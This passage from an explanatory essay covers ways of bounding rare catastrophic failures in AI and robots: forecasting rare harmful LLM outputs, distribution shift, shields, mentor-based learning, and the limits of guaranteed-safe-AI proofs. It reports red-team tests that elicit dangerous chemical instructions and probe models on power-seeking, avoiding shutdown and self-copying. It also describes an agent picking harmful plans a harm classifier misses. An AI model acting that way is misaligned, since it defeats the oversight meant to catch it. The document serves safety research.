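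They then look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and ask how the top value grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the negative logarithm of the top value falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.2 for the worst in a million, a probability of 6.5%. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

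In the first experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to extract instructions for making the substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. When they forecast for 90,000 queries from 900, it was that close 86% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

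The tail method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a developer who wants to know whether a behaviour occurs once in a million or once in a billion queries needs the right order of magnitude. In a later test on complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where harmful answers were more common, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

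The method also worked for misaligned actions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. For individual questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. When the small test contained no case in which the model preferred the misaligned choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

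These forecasts avoid part of the problem of never having seen the event, because they rely on small probabilities that testers can measure before it occurs. Like splitting, they need warning signs. If a model behaves badly only when a query contains one particular password, every other query has an elicitation probability of zero, and a line through the ten highest values can't predict the bad behavior. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating twice as far on a logarithmic scale, with nothing to check the result against.

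*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to language models. Its method, RareTrap, needs access only to the tested model's answers. It turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt, using a second language model's internal representation of words, and measures how extreme the answer is. It then keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates similar ones, and repeats. The team looked for excessively long answers and endless repetition, and found severe cases in all 12 models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimated the probability of these cases with as few as 200 queries.

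Splitting suits both behaviours because they come in degrees. An answer, for example, can be a little too long or much too long. The method would be harder to use on a model that either gives away a password or doesn't. The resulting probability also applies only to the prompts this procedure generates by drawing random numbers, which is not how users write prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment, and that the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts.

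OpenAI has developed an alternative that simulates realistic conversations. According to Eshra and colleagues, it can estimate how often a behaviour occurs under deployment-like conditions, but it becomes less precise for rarer behaviours. The other approach can measure very rare events but uses artificial inputs.

### When the inputs change

All these methods assume that the system meets the same kinds of situations in use as in testing. Let f(x) be the chance of a catastrophe in situation x, and let T(x) and U(x) be the probabilities of that situation in testing and in use. Testing estimates the sum of T(x)f(x) over all situations, but the real risk is the sum of U(x)f(x). If no situation is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the real risk is at most r times the risk in testing. If some situation occurs in use but never in testing, no such r exists, and the test gives no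 information about f for that situation.

For example, suppose a robot always fails in thick fog, and only then, and that thick fog occurs in one test episode in 1,000. Completing 300 episodes without a failure supports a 1% risk limit at 95% confidence, and the robot has a 74% chance of doing so. If the designer then sends it to a coast where one day in five is foggy, it fails on 20% of days. Fog is 200 times as common there, so the 1% limit rises to 200% and no longer constrains the failure rate.

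Small shifts between testing and use also matter when the tolerated risk is small. If the probability of every event differs by at most d between the two, the real risk can exceed the tested risk by as much as d. For a risk limit of one in a million, d must be well under one in a million. To check this, the designer needs millions of samples of the situations the system will meet in use, and has to collect them before deployment.

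The same problem affects each of the other methods:

- The staged tests with the child multiply the car's failure rate by how often children run into the road. Near a school, the second number is wrong.
- The Bayesian table assumes that the failure rate p is the same during the test and afterwards. Strigini writes that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong. He and his colleagues have since tried to allow for changes in the car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove.
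- Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and say that they did not study shifts between the two. A beta test helps with this, but not if the queries change over time.
- The PAC guarantee for "safe for H steps" holds for the transition probabilities that the learner sampled. A deadline does not protect it if those probabilities change.

Changing the system has the same effect as changing its surroundings. A driving record applies to the software and cars that produced it, and Waymo has changed both. In December 2025 it issued a software recall because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. According to The Machine Record, an online case registry, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it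 had fully installed the new software. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents. A company can have an excellent overall crash rate and still have a fault that appears only in an uncommon situation.

Some shifts turn out to be harmless. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June 2026 and found that its safety record held up there. The evidence is convincing for injuries of any kind, with 0.93 crashes per million miles against 6.60 for human drivers. It is not yet informative for serious injuries. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles, so average human drivers would match Waymo's count of zero about 30% of the time. The evidence for the new city comes from driving there, and it accumulates as slowly as before.

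Adversaries make the shift from testing to deployment as bad as it can be. Suppose one query in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A test on a random sample of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing all such queries. Someone who finds one can send it repeatedly and publish it, which raises its frequency from one in a million to whatever attackers choose.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the model during deployment, so that developers can update the forecast as real queries arrive and notice when the highest elicitation probability starts to rise. Monitoring makes shift less of a problem for harms that build up gradually or that developers can correct. But if a catastrophic transition comes without warning, developers will detect it only after the damage is permanent.

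## What must be known in advance to guarantee that a catastrophe is avoided?

Observation alone cannot rule out a catastrophic transition that nobody has seen, so a guarantee must depend partly on what the designer knows before the agent starts. Jothimurugan and colleagues list assumptions under which learners regain PAC guarantees for infinite-horizon formulas. The designer may know a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, a limit on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, or which transitions are possible. Other research gives the agent a helper who already knows the dangers.

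### A minimum transition probability

Suppose the designer knows a number p_min above zero such that every transition is either impossible or at least this likely. A learner has tried one action n times in one state and has only ever landed in states it had already seen follow that action. If the action could also lead somewhere else, the learner would have missed that outcome n times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1 − p_min)^n. To keep this chance at δ or below, the learner needs

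n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

samples. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this test to decide whether an agent that keeps circling among the same states could still leave them. The table gives n for δ = 0.001.

| Minimum transition probability | Samples of one action in one state | Time at one sample a second |
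|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 688 | 11 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 69,075 | 19 hours |
| One in a million | 6.9 million | 80 days |
| One in a billion | 6.9 billion | 219 years |

Assuming that the probability of a catastrophic transition is either zero or at least p_min makes a test without catastrophes much stronger evidence of safety, because a long enough test can distinguish the two cases. For example, if p_min = 0.01, an assessor who starts out 50% confident that an action is harmless becomes 99.9% confident after 688 samples without a catastrophe. This confidence holds however many times the action is repeated, whereas confidence under the cautious Bayesian method without p_min fell back to 50%.

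The learner has to be right about every state and action, so Ashok and colleagues split δ evenly across all the actions in the states the learner has visited, and then across the possible outcomes of each action. An action has at most 1/p_min outcomes, since each has a probability of at least p_min. With 100 states, four actions in each and p_min = 0.01, an overall δ of 0.001 leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each outcome. This raises the number of samples per action from 688 to 1,742. The increase is modest because the number of samples grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

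The first algorithms of this kind were far too slow to use. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) gives a PAC algorithm for "eventually" goals that needs p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. Ashok and colleagues calculated that the algorithm would take about 10³³⁸ steps to update its first estimate on a benchmark with 272 states. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) corrected errors in the original proofs and left a better treatment of rare events to future work.

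Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, showed that knowing p_min alone is enough for systems in which no agent chooses actions. Their method stops each run once it has circled among the same states for long enough. At p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each of these states give 99% confidence that the run can never leave them, however large the rest of the system is. Ashok and colleagues extended the idea to systems in which an agent chooses actions.

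### Who can vouch for p_min?

Daca and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and anyone with a system's description in a modelling language can read off its smallest transition probability. The assumption is much harder to justify for catastrophes, because the bound has to hold even for transitions nobody has thought of.

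Suppose the designer assumes that p_min is one in a million, but the environment contains a catastrophic transition with probability one in ten million. A learner that takes the required 6.9 million samples misses it about half the time, and nothing in the data then shows that the assumption was wrong.

The size of p_min also depends on the length of the time step the designer chooses. A fault that strikes once a year on average has a probability of about one in 8,760 per step if steps last an hour, and about one in 32 million if they last a second. At δ = 0.001, the learner needs about 60,500 samples in the first case and 218 million in the second, but both take 6.9 years to collect. In physical terms, p_min is a claim about how often the rarest possible event happens, and checking for that event at this δ takes 6.9 times its average waiting time.

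A learner that does not know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can reach an exactly optimal policy in the limit by refining its estimates of such parameters. As with other kinds of learning in the limit, the learner never finds out when its guess is low enough.

Even a correct p_min gives no protection if the designer misuses the statistics. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most published methods make the same error. These methods estimate the transition probabilities and collect more data until the result is precise enough, but they use the full error allowance δ at every check. Stopping at the first good result makes errors more likely, because each check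 is another chance to be wrong. Similarly, a faulty product with a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent inspections has a 64% chance of passing at least one.

Kueffner and colleagues use running estimates, with a single error probability δ covering all the checks together. Their program needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best. The published correctness proofs of existing programs do not hold, but Kueffner and colleagues found no program that reliably gave wrong answers, because the programs use very cautious estimates.

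The guarantee also applies only to the policy the learner returns at the end. If an action leads into the water 1% of the time, a learner that tries it 688 times falls in about seven times. Kueffner and colleagues say that their method explores unsafe states. Such exploration is harmless in a simulator, but a robot that cannot recover from falling in cannot use p_min to find out what is dangerous.

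### Limits on how long things take

A designer can limit how long the agent takes to show its long-run behaviour instead of how rare a transition can be. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presents a method that needs a number of samples polynomial in a horizon T. The learned policy's chance of success within T steps is close to the best possible chance of ever succeeding. This works only if T is long enough for a good policy to succeed. Later papers disagree about what else the method assumes. Ashok and colleagues say it requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle, while others say it requires knowing the support, meaning which transitions are possible.

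Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, make the time limit precise with a quantity called the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, and those states determine whether the run satisfies the formula. A policy's recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in such a group at least twice. An environment's recurrence time is the longest of any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

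If T is known and there are no actions to choose, learning is simple. The learner generates runs of length T, looks at which states each one ends up repeating, and counts how many satisfy the formula. With ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs give the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. When the agent can choose actions, the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities very precisely, and the cost rises steeply with T. According to Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, the number of samples grows as

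S³AT³/ε⁴,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

A known T also restricts how rare a catastrophe can be. Perez and colleagues show this with an agent that must stay in one state, as in an earlier example. One of its actions is perfectly safe, and the other makes it leave with probability p each time. If p is one in a million, an agent that repeats the risky action needs about 3 million steps to have a 95% chance of leaving, so T is about 3 million at ε = 0.05. A designer who sets T to 1,000 is therefore assuming that p is either zero or at least about 0.003. In effect, the designer assumes that any policy that will eventually cause a catastrophe will probably do so within T steps. Nobody knows whether this is true for slow leaks and delayed reactions.

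A designer can calculate a limit on T from p_min, but it is usually too large to be useful. For 10 states and p_min = 0.01, Perez and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 7 × 10²¹ steps at ε = 0.05, because in the worst case a run has to make 10 unlikely moves in a row.

### Fast success and slow failure

For "eventually" goals, the designer needs to know only how quickly good policies succeed. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) introduced a measure of this called the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, explain that an upper bound on this distance lets the learner replace the endless run with a finite one.

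Suppose the successful runs of the best policy take 100 steps on average. Then at most 5% of them can take more than 2,000 steps, because otherwise the average would be above 100. The best policy's chance of reaching the goal within 2,000 steps is therefore within 0.05 of its chance of ever reaching it. A learner can look for the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal within 2,000 steps, and running that policy for longer cannot lower its chance of success.

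This argument fails for "never enter q", because running a policy for longer can only reduce its chance of staying safe. A policy that is safe for 2,000 steps may fail at step 50,000, so the learner needs an upper bound on how long bad policies take to fail. A designer who knows that a delivery robot's successful trips take 100 steps still doesn't know how long its battery takes to catch fire.

Wagner and colleagues use a limit that does cover bad policies. Their transient time, B, is the longest average time that any fixed policy takes to enter the states it will keep revisiting. If q is permanent, the learner needs about B/ε² samples per state and action, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to find a policy that is close to the best at reaching a goal, subject to a cap on the risk of entering q. For the risky action with p at one in a million, B is at least a million, so B/ε² is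 at least 400 million at ε = 0.05.

They also prove that B is not enough for goals of the form "again and again". Suppose a robot in a corridor has two actions. One takes it to the charger with probability p, after which it returns to the corridor, and the other always leaves it in the corridor. The robot settles almost immediately under either action, so B is tiny however small p is. Only the first action satisfies "visit the charger again and again", but the learner cannot tell the two apart until it has seen a visit, so the number of samples has to grow as 1/p.

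### If every state can be reached again

Some learning methods assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues use this assumption to learn from a single endless run without resets, by turning a temporal logic goal into a long-run average reward. They prove that their method converges but don't say how many samples it needs.

The main result covers only goals that no finite beginning of a run can violate and that stay satisfied when any finite sequence of events is added to the front of a satisfying run. "Visit the charger again and again" qualifies, because a robot that has neglected the charger for a year can still start visiting it. "Never enter q" doesn't qualify, because one visit to q violates it permanently. The closest goal that qualifies is F G ¬q, "from some moment on, never enter q". If q is a flooded kitchen, a robot that floods the kitchen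 1,000 times and then stops forever still satisfies this goal.

The exclusion makes sense because the assumption that the agent can always return to where it was rules out catastrophic transitions, which cannot be undone. The assumption suits a robot that can drive back to its starting point and clean up, but it does not cover irreversible mistakes.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

A designer may know which states each action can lead to without knowing the probabilities. In the following example, a robot must never enter the water.

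| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Go | Path |
| Path | Back | Dock |
| Path | On | Path, ledge |
| Ledge | Back | Path, water |
| Ledge | On | Slope |
| Slope | Back | Ledge, water |
| Slope | On | Water |
| Water | Any | Water |

To find the states from which the robot can surely stay dry, we first mark the water as lost. We then mark any state in which every action can lead to a lost state, and repeat until nothing changes:

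1. The slope is lost, because both of its actions can lead to the water.
2. The ledge is lost, because "back" can lead to the water and "on" leads to the slope.
3. The path is not lost, because "back" leads to the dock. The dock is not lost either, so the procedure stops.

The safe set consists of the dock and the path. The robot may use either action at the dock, but on the path it must go back, because "on" can take it to the ledge. If it follows these rules, it stays dry forever with probability 1. If it reaches the ledge, it has some chance of ending up in the water whatever it does next.

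The calculation uses no probabilities or samples. Whether the robot slips off the ledge half the time or one time in a trillion, no strategy guarantees safety from there. Likewise, in the earlier pair of environments with h and q, a designer who knows that a1 can lead to h but not to q can choose a1 immediately, even if the exit probability is one in a billion.

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies this calculation to learning agents. It uses a temporal logic formula and a model of the relevant part of the environment to construct a separate program called a shield. The shield either gives the learner a list of permitted actions in each state or checks each action the learner chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe.

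In the example, the learner could explore by waiting, going and coming back, but whenever it chose "on" from the path, the shield would substitute "back". For formulas that depend on history, such as "never enter the store room before visiting the wash room", the shield also tracks which relevant events have happened.

The shield keeps the robot dry during and after training, even if the learner behind it is a neural network that nobody understands, is badly trained, or has a poor reward. The impossibility theorem does not limit this guarantee, because the agent learns nothing about safety. The theorem still limits guarantees about reaching the flag, which the agent may have to learn.

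A shield requires a surely safe starting point. If the robot starts on the ledge, every action carries some risk, and choosing the best one requires knowing the probabilities. In that case, knowing which transitions are possible does not fully restore the PAC guarantee. Suppose that in the start state, a1 exits to h with probability 0.9p and to q with probability 0.1p, while a2 does the reverse, and that a second environment swaps the two actions. The possible transitions are the same in both environments, so a learner that has seen no exit cannot tell which one it is in. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p.

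A learner that knows the support knows that an exit is possible, so, unlike in the two-room example, it can keep sampling until it has seen enough exits.

Ashok and colleagues measured how much this kind of knowledge helps by running their algorithm on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. With only p_min, the algorithm bounded the best possible probability of reaching the goal within an interval narrower than 0.1 on six problems, and it learned nothing on five. When it also knew how many next states each action had, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16.

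A count of an action's possible next states is easier to supply than a full list, but it gives less protection. If an action has three possible outcomes and the learner has seen two, it knows that a third exists but not whether it is another room or the water.

### When the list of transitions is wrong

In most real environments, almost any action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. If the designer includes all these possibilities, the safe set is empty and the shield can't permit any action. So the designer has to leave out transitions that seem too unlikely to matter, which again requires a judgement about probabilities. If the omitted transitions have a total probability of at most one in a billion per step, the risk they add over a million steps is at most 0.1%. Over an endless run, this upper bound rises to 100%.

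The designer can also leave out a transition by mistake. Suppose the path is old and can collapse into the water when the robot turns back. The correct entry for "back" is then "dock, water", which makes the path a lost state, so the only safe choice is to wait at the dock. A shield built from the original table would permit the dangerous action every time, and the error would not show up in experience until the path collapsed.

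A designer who knows p_min can use part of the permitted error to learn which transitions are possible (the support), as Kueffner and colleagues describe, and then compute the safe set. But without a simulator, learning that the path can collapse requires taking it until it does, so someone must already know about the danger to guarantee that it is avoided.

### A helper who knows the dangers

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can sometimes hand a decision over to an advisor. If the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and always has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action, Kosoy proves a limit on how much the agent loses compared with one that knew the environment. The proof doesn't assume that the environment can be reset or that every mistake is recoverable, but it does assume finite numbers of states, actions and candidate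 environments.

An advisor solves the problem of h and q in one step. The agent lets the advisor make its first decision, and the advisor chooses a1. Since the advisor avoids traps, a1 must be the action that leads to h, and the agent can repeat it forever. The agent does not have to see an exit, so the size of p does not matter.

An agent that asked about everything would be safe but would never become independent, so the number of questions matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that meets a new situation in every round and can either act or ask a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of surviving all the rounds. The agent can also transfer what it has learned between similar situations, because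 an action that is safe in one is nearly as safe in the other.

There is a proof that, in general, an agent either has to keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

A simplified version shows why similarity alone is not enough. Let each situation be a random point between 0 and 1, and divide this line into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe equal to the point's distance from the nearest section boundary, so risks never jump between neighbouring points. This distance is at most 0.00005 and averages 0.000025. An agent that has asked 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 90%, it guesses wrong half the time. Over a million rounds, it would cause about 11 catastrophes on average, so its chance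 of avoiding all of them is about one in 80,000.

The agent does better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern it can learn. Suppose the first action is safe below some threshold and the second is safe above it, and the agent knows this but not where the threshold is. It asks the mentor only when a situation falls between the highest point at which the mentor chose the first action and the lowest point at which the mentor chose the second, because everywhere else it already knows which action is safe. With a threshold of 0.5 and random situations, it asks about 27 questions in the first million rounds and never takes a risk.

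The order of the situations matters too. If an adversary always picked a point in the middle of the remaining gap, the agent would have to ask the mentor every time. The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues therefore requires either that the situations cannot concentrate in tiny regions chosen to confuse the agent, or that the mentor's possible policies are simple enough that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes. Under either condition, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

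In that work, the agent's actions do not affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) removes this restriction and covers Markov decision processes with traps. The agent's total loss compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, and it never needs a reset.

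The agent can still ask a great many questions even if their number grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. For example, if the number of questions grew as T^0.9, the agent would ask in 25% of the first million steps and 6% of the first trillion.

An agent of this kind can also cope with some changes that ordinary testing can't handle. If the robot that always fails in fog asks whenever a situation is unlike those it has answers for, it will ask when fog arrives. This requires sensors that register the fog and a measure of similarity that treats a foggy road as different from a clear one.

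The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor's own choices carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, an agent that imitates them perfectly carries the same risk. The mentor also has to know which actions are dangerous. An experienced operator can warn a robot about the old path because other people have fallen through it. But if nobody knows that two chemicals react after a month in the same tank, the operator will approve storing them together even if the robot asks first.

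## Do logical objectives make alignment verifiable?

A proof that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, inherits any mistakes in its assumptions. This limits a common argument for temporal logic, which is that if a designer states an objective as a formula, engineers can verify alignment instead of hoping that training on a reward had the right effect. Writing the formula is only the first of four steps from an intention to a guarantee, and each step can fail even if the others succeed.

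| Step | How it can fail for a robot that must stay dry | Does the unlearnability theorem limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the right formula | The robot stays dry by blocking the only fire exit | No |
| Label the states correctly | A puddle has no "water" label | No |
| Obtain a true world model | The model leaves out that the path can collapse | Yes, if the model has to come from samples |
| Find or check a policy in the model | The model has too many states to search | No |

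The theorem takes the formula and the labels as given. The difficulty lies entirely in finding out which environment the agent is in.

### Checking an endless run in finite time

If engineers have a world model and a fixed policy, checking the policy is a calculation, even for an infinite-horizon formula. Suppose a policy takes the robot along a wet corridor. At each step the robot reaches a dry exit with probability 0.01, slips into the water with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays in the corridor. Let x be the chance that it ever ends up in the water. After one step it is either in the water, safe, or back in the situation it started from, so

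x = 0.001 + 0.989x,

which gives x = 1/11, or about 9%. This covers the whole endless run. Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve large systems of such equations.

"Always" formulas can be even easier to check. In the earlier example, the robot may wait at the dock, go to the path, and come back. To prove that it stays dry forever, it is enough to check that neither place is water and that each of these three moves ends at the dock or on the path. If the robot starts in this set and no permitted move leaves it, the robot can never reach the water. Logicians call such a set an invariant.

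The obstacle at this step is the number of states. A system of 30 on/off switches has about a billion. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for computing a policy from a model and a formula give results that are correct by design. However, these methods need explicit, finite models and must explore them exhaustively, so they are impractical in the open-ended environments where learning works best.

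### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, has proposed a general approach to AI safety built on these steps. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example in a probabilistic temporal logic.
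- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The approach works with any AI system, including one that nobody can interpret, because the verifier only has to check what the system produces. Even when a proof is very hard to find, checking it is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof while people trust only the small checking program.

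Yang's thesis argues instead that a truly safe and aligned system needs both a formal statement of the user's intent and a learner guaranteed to find a good policy for it. Yang considers both essential in high-stakes areas such as driving, healthcare and finance, though perhaps unnecessary for a task like writing humorous text. But Yang's own theorem shows that no learner can have this guarantee for "always safe" unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a reliable learner as long as the verifier rejects bad policies, but the verifier then needs a world model that someone can trust.

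Dalrymple and colleagues argue for building such models because testing is weak. Over long horizons, conditions in use become less likely to match those in testing. They add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume a mismatch. A good model can cover situations that no test contained. They give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, that understanding came only after many collapses.

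The definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects, which means allowing everything that could really happen and possibly more. The shield that works from a list of possible transitions, including doubtful ones, uses a simple model of this kind. Whatever the verifier proves about an over-approximated model is also true of the real environment, even if nobody knows the exact probabilities. No model can predict people accurately, so the paper suggests listing a set of possible human behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each one.

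The words "if feasible" matter a great deal here. Without over-approximation, the proof is only as good as the model's match with reality.

### A proof with one transition missing

Suppose the dock and the path stand on an old pier that, at every step, has a one in a million chance of collapsing and dropping the robot into the water. The engineers don't know this, so their model leaves the transition out. The verifier checks the three permitted moves and correctly proves that, in the model, the robot never gets wet. The actual chance that the robot gets wet within n steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n.

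| Steps | Violation probability in the model | Real violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 0 | 63% |
| 10 million | 0 | 99.995% |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form of this calculation in a footnote. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the real system satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. They state the bound for a finite horizon, and for any fixed ε above zero it falls to zero as n grows. A proof of "always safe" therefore needs a model with no dangerous omissions, or at least none that can recur indefinitely.

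If the engineers' only evidence for the model is that it has never been wrong so far, they need to observe as many steps without a model error as they would need failure-free steps when testing the robot directly. For a 1% risk over a million steps, that is about 300 million steps. In this case, a proof does not reduce the amount of testing.

A proof can still save work in two ways. Engineers can reuse one well-tested model to check many policies, as long as the new policies stay in the parts of the environment that the tests covered. They can also base the model on knowledge from sources other than tests. For example, a structural engineer who inspects the pier can learn more about its chance of collapse than someone who watches it stand for a year.

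In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot learns a world model while using the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the agent should track how reliable its model is in each region, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. This would catch omissions in places with little data, but not at the pier, where the robot has plenty of data and none of it shows the danger.

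### Errors in the formula and the labels

"The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is easy to write as G ¬harm, but defining "harm" and labelling the states where it occurs are both hard, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people disagree about borderline cases.

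One option they describe is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to determine when its basic statements hold. The labelling function is then a classifier, so a proof of G ¬harm shows only that the agent never enters a state that the classifier labels as harmful.

Even a small error rate in the labels can let harmful actions through. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that an agent proposes would cause harm, the verifier blocks every action that the classifier flags, and the classifier misses 2% of the harmful ones. Then one proposed action in 50,000 is harmful and gets through. Over 10,000 proposed actions, the chance of at least one such action is 18%, although the agent never violates the formula as the verifier evaluates it. To keep the chance below 1% over a million proposed actions, the classifier can miss at most one harmful action in 100,000. Confirming this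 with 95% confidence requires testing the classifier on about 300,000 harmful examples without a miss.

This calculation assumes that the agent's choices are independent of the classifier's mistakes. The risk can be much higher if the agent searches for the best permitted plan. Suppose it has 1,000 plans to choose from, 100 of them are harmful, and the classifier independently misses each harmful one with probability 2%. On average, about two harmful plans remain among some 900 permitted ones, so an agent that picks at random chooses a harmful plan about 0.2% of the time. But if the harmful plans are shortcuts that score higher than all the safe ones, the agent chooses a harmful plan whenever the classifier has missed at least one, which happens 87% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem as Goodhart's law, where a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop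 doing so when a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

Learning the specification from human behaviour does not solve this. Most kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, fit many different reward functions, so we could not tell which one people actually have.

A designer can sometimes avoid using a label that is hard to define. A collision between a car and a person is much easier to define than correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so the paper recommends specifying safety for the whole car instead of for its vision system. A designer can describe a collision in terms of positions and speeds, but can't describe misleading advice that way.

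### The dispute over world models

Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim for proofs in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with simple components, such as sensors, memory and processors, and using physics to prove that each meets its specification. Larger systems would then rely on the proofs of their parts. One reason to include the hardware is that attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the chips it ran on.

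*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal proofs will not protect against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Engineers used the formal tool PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that the software would not fail because of internal bugs, but it did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

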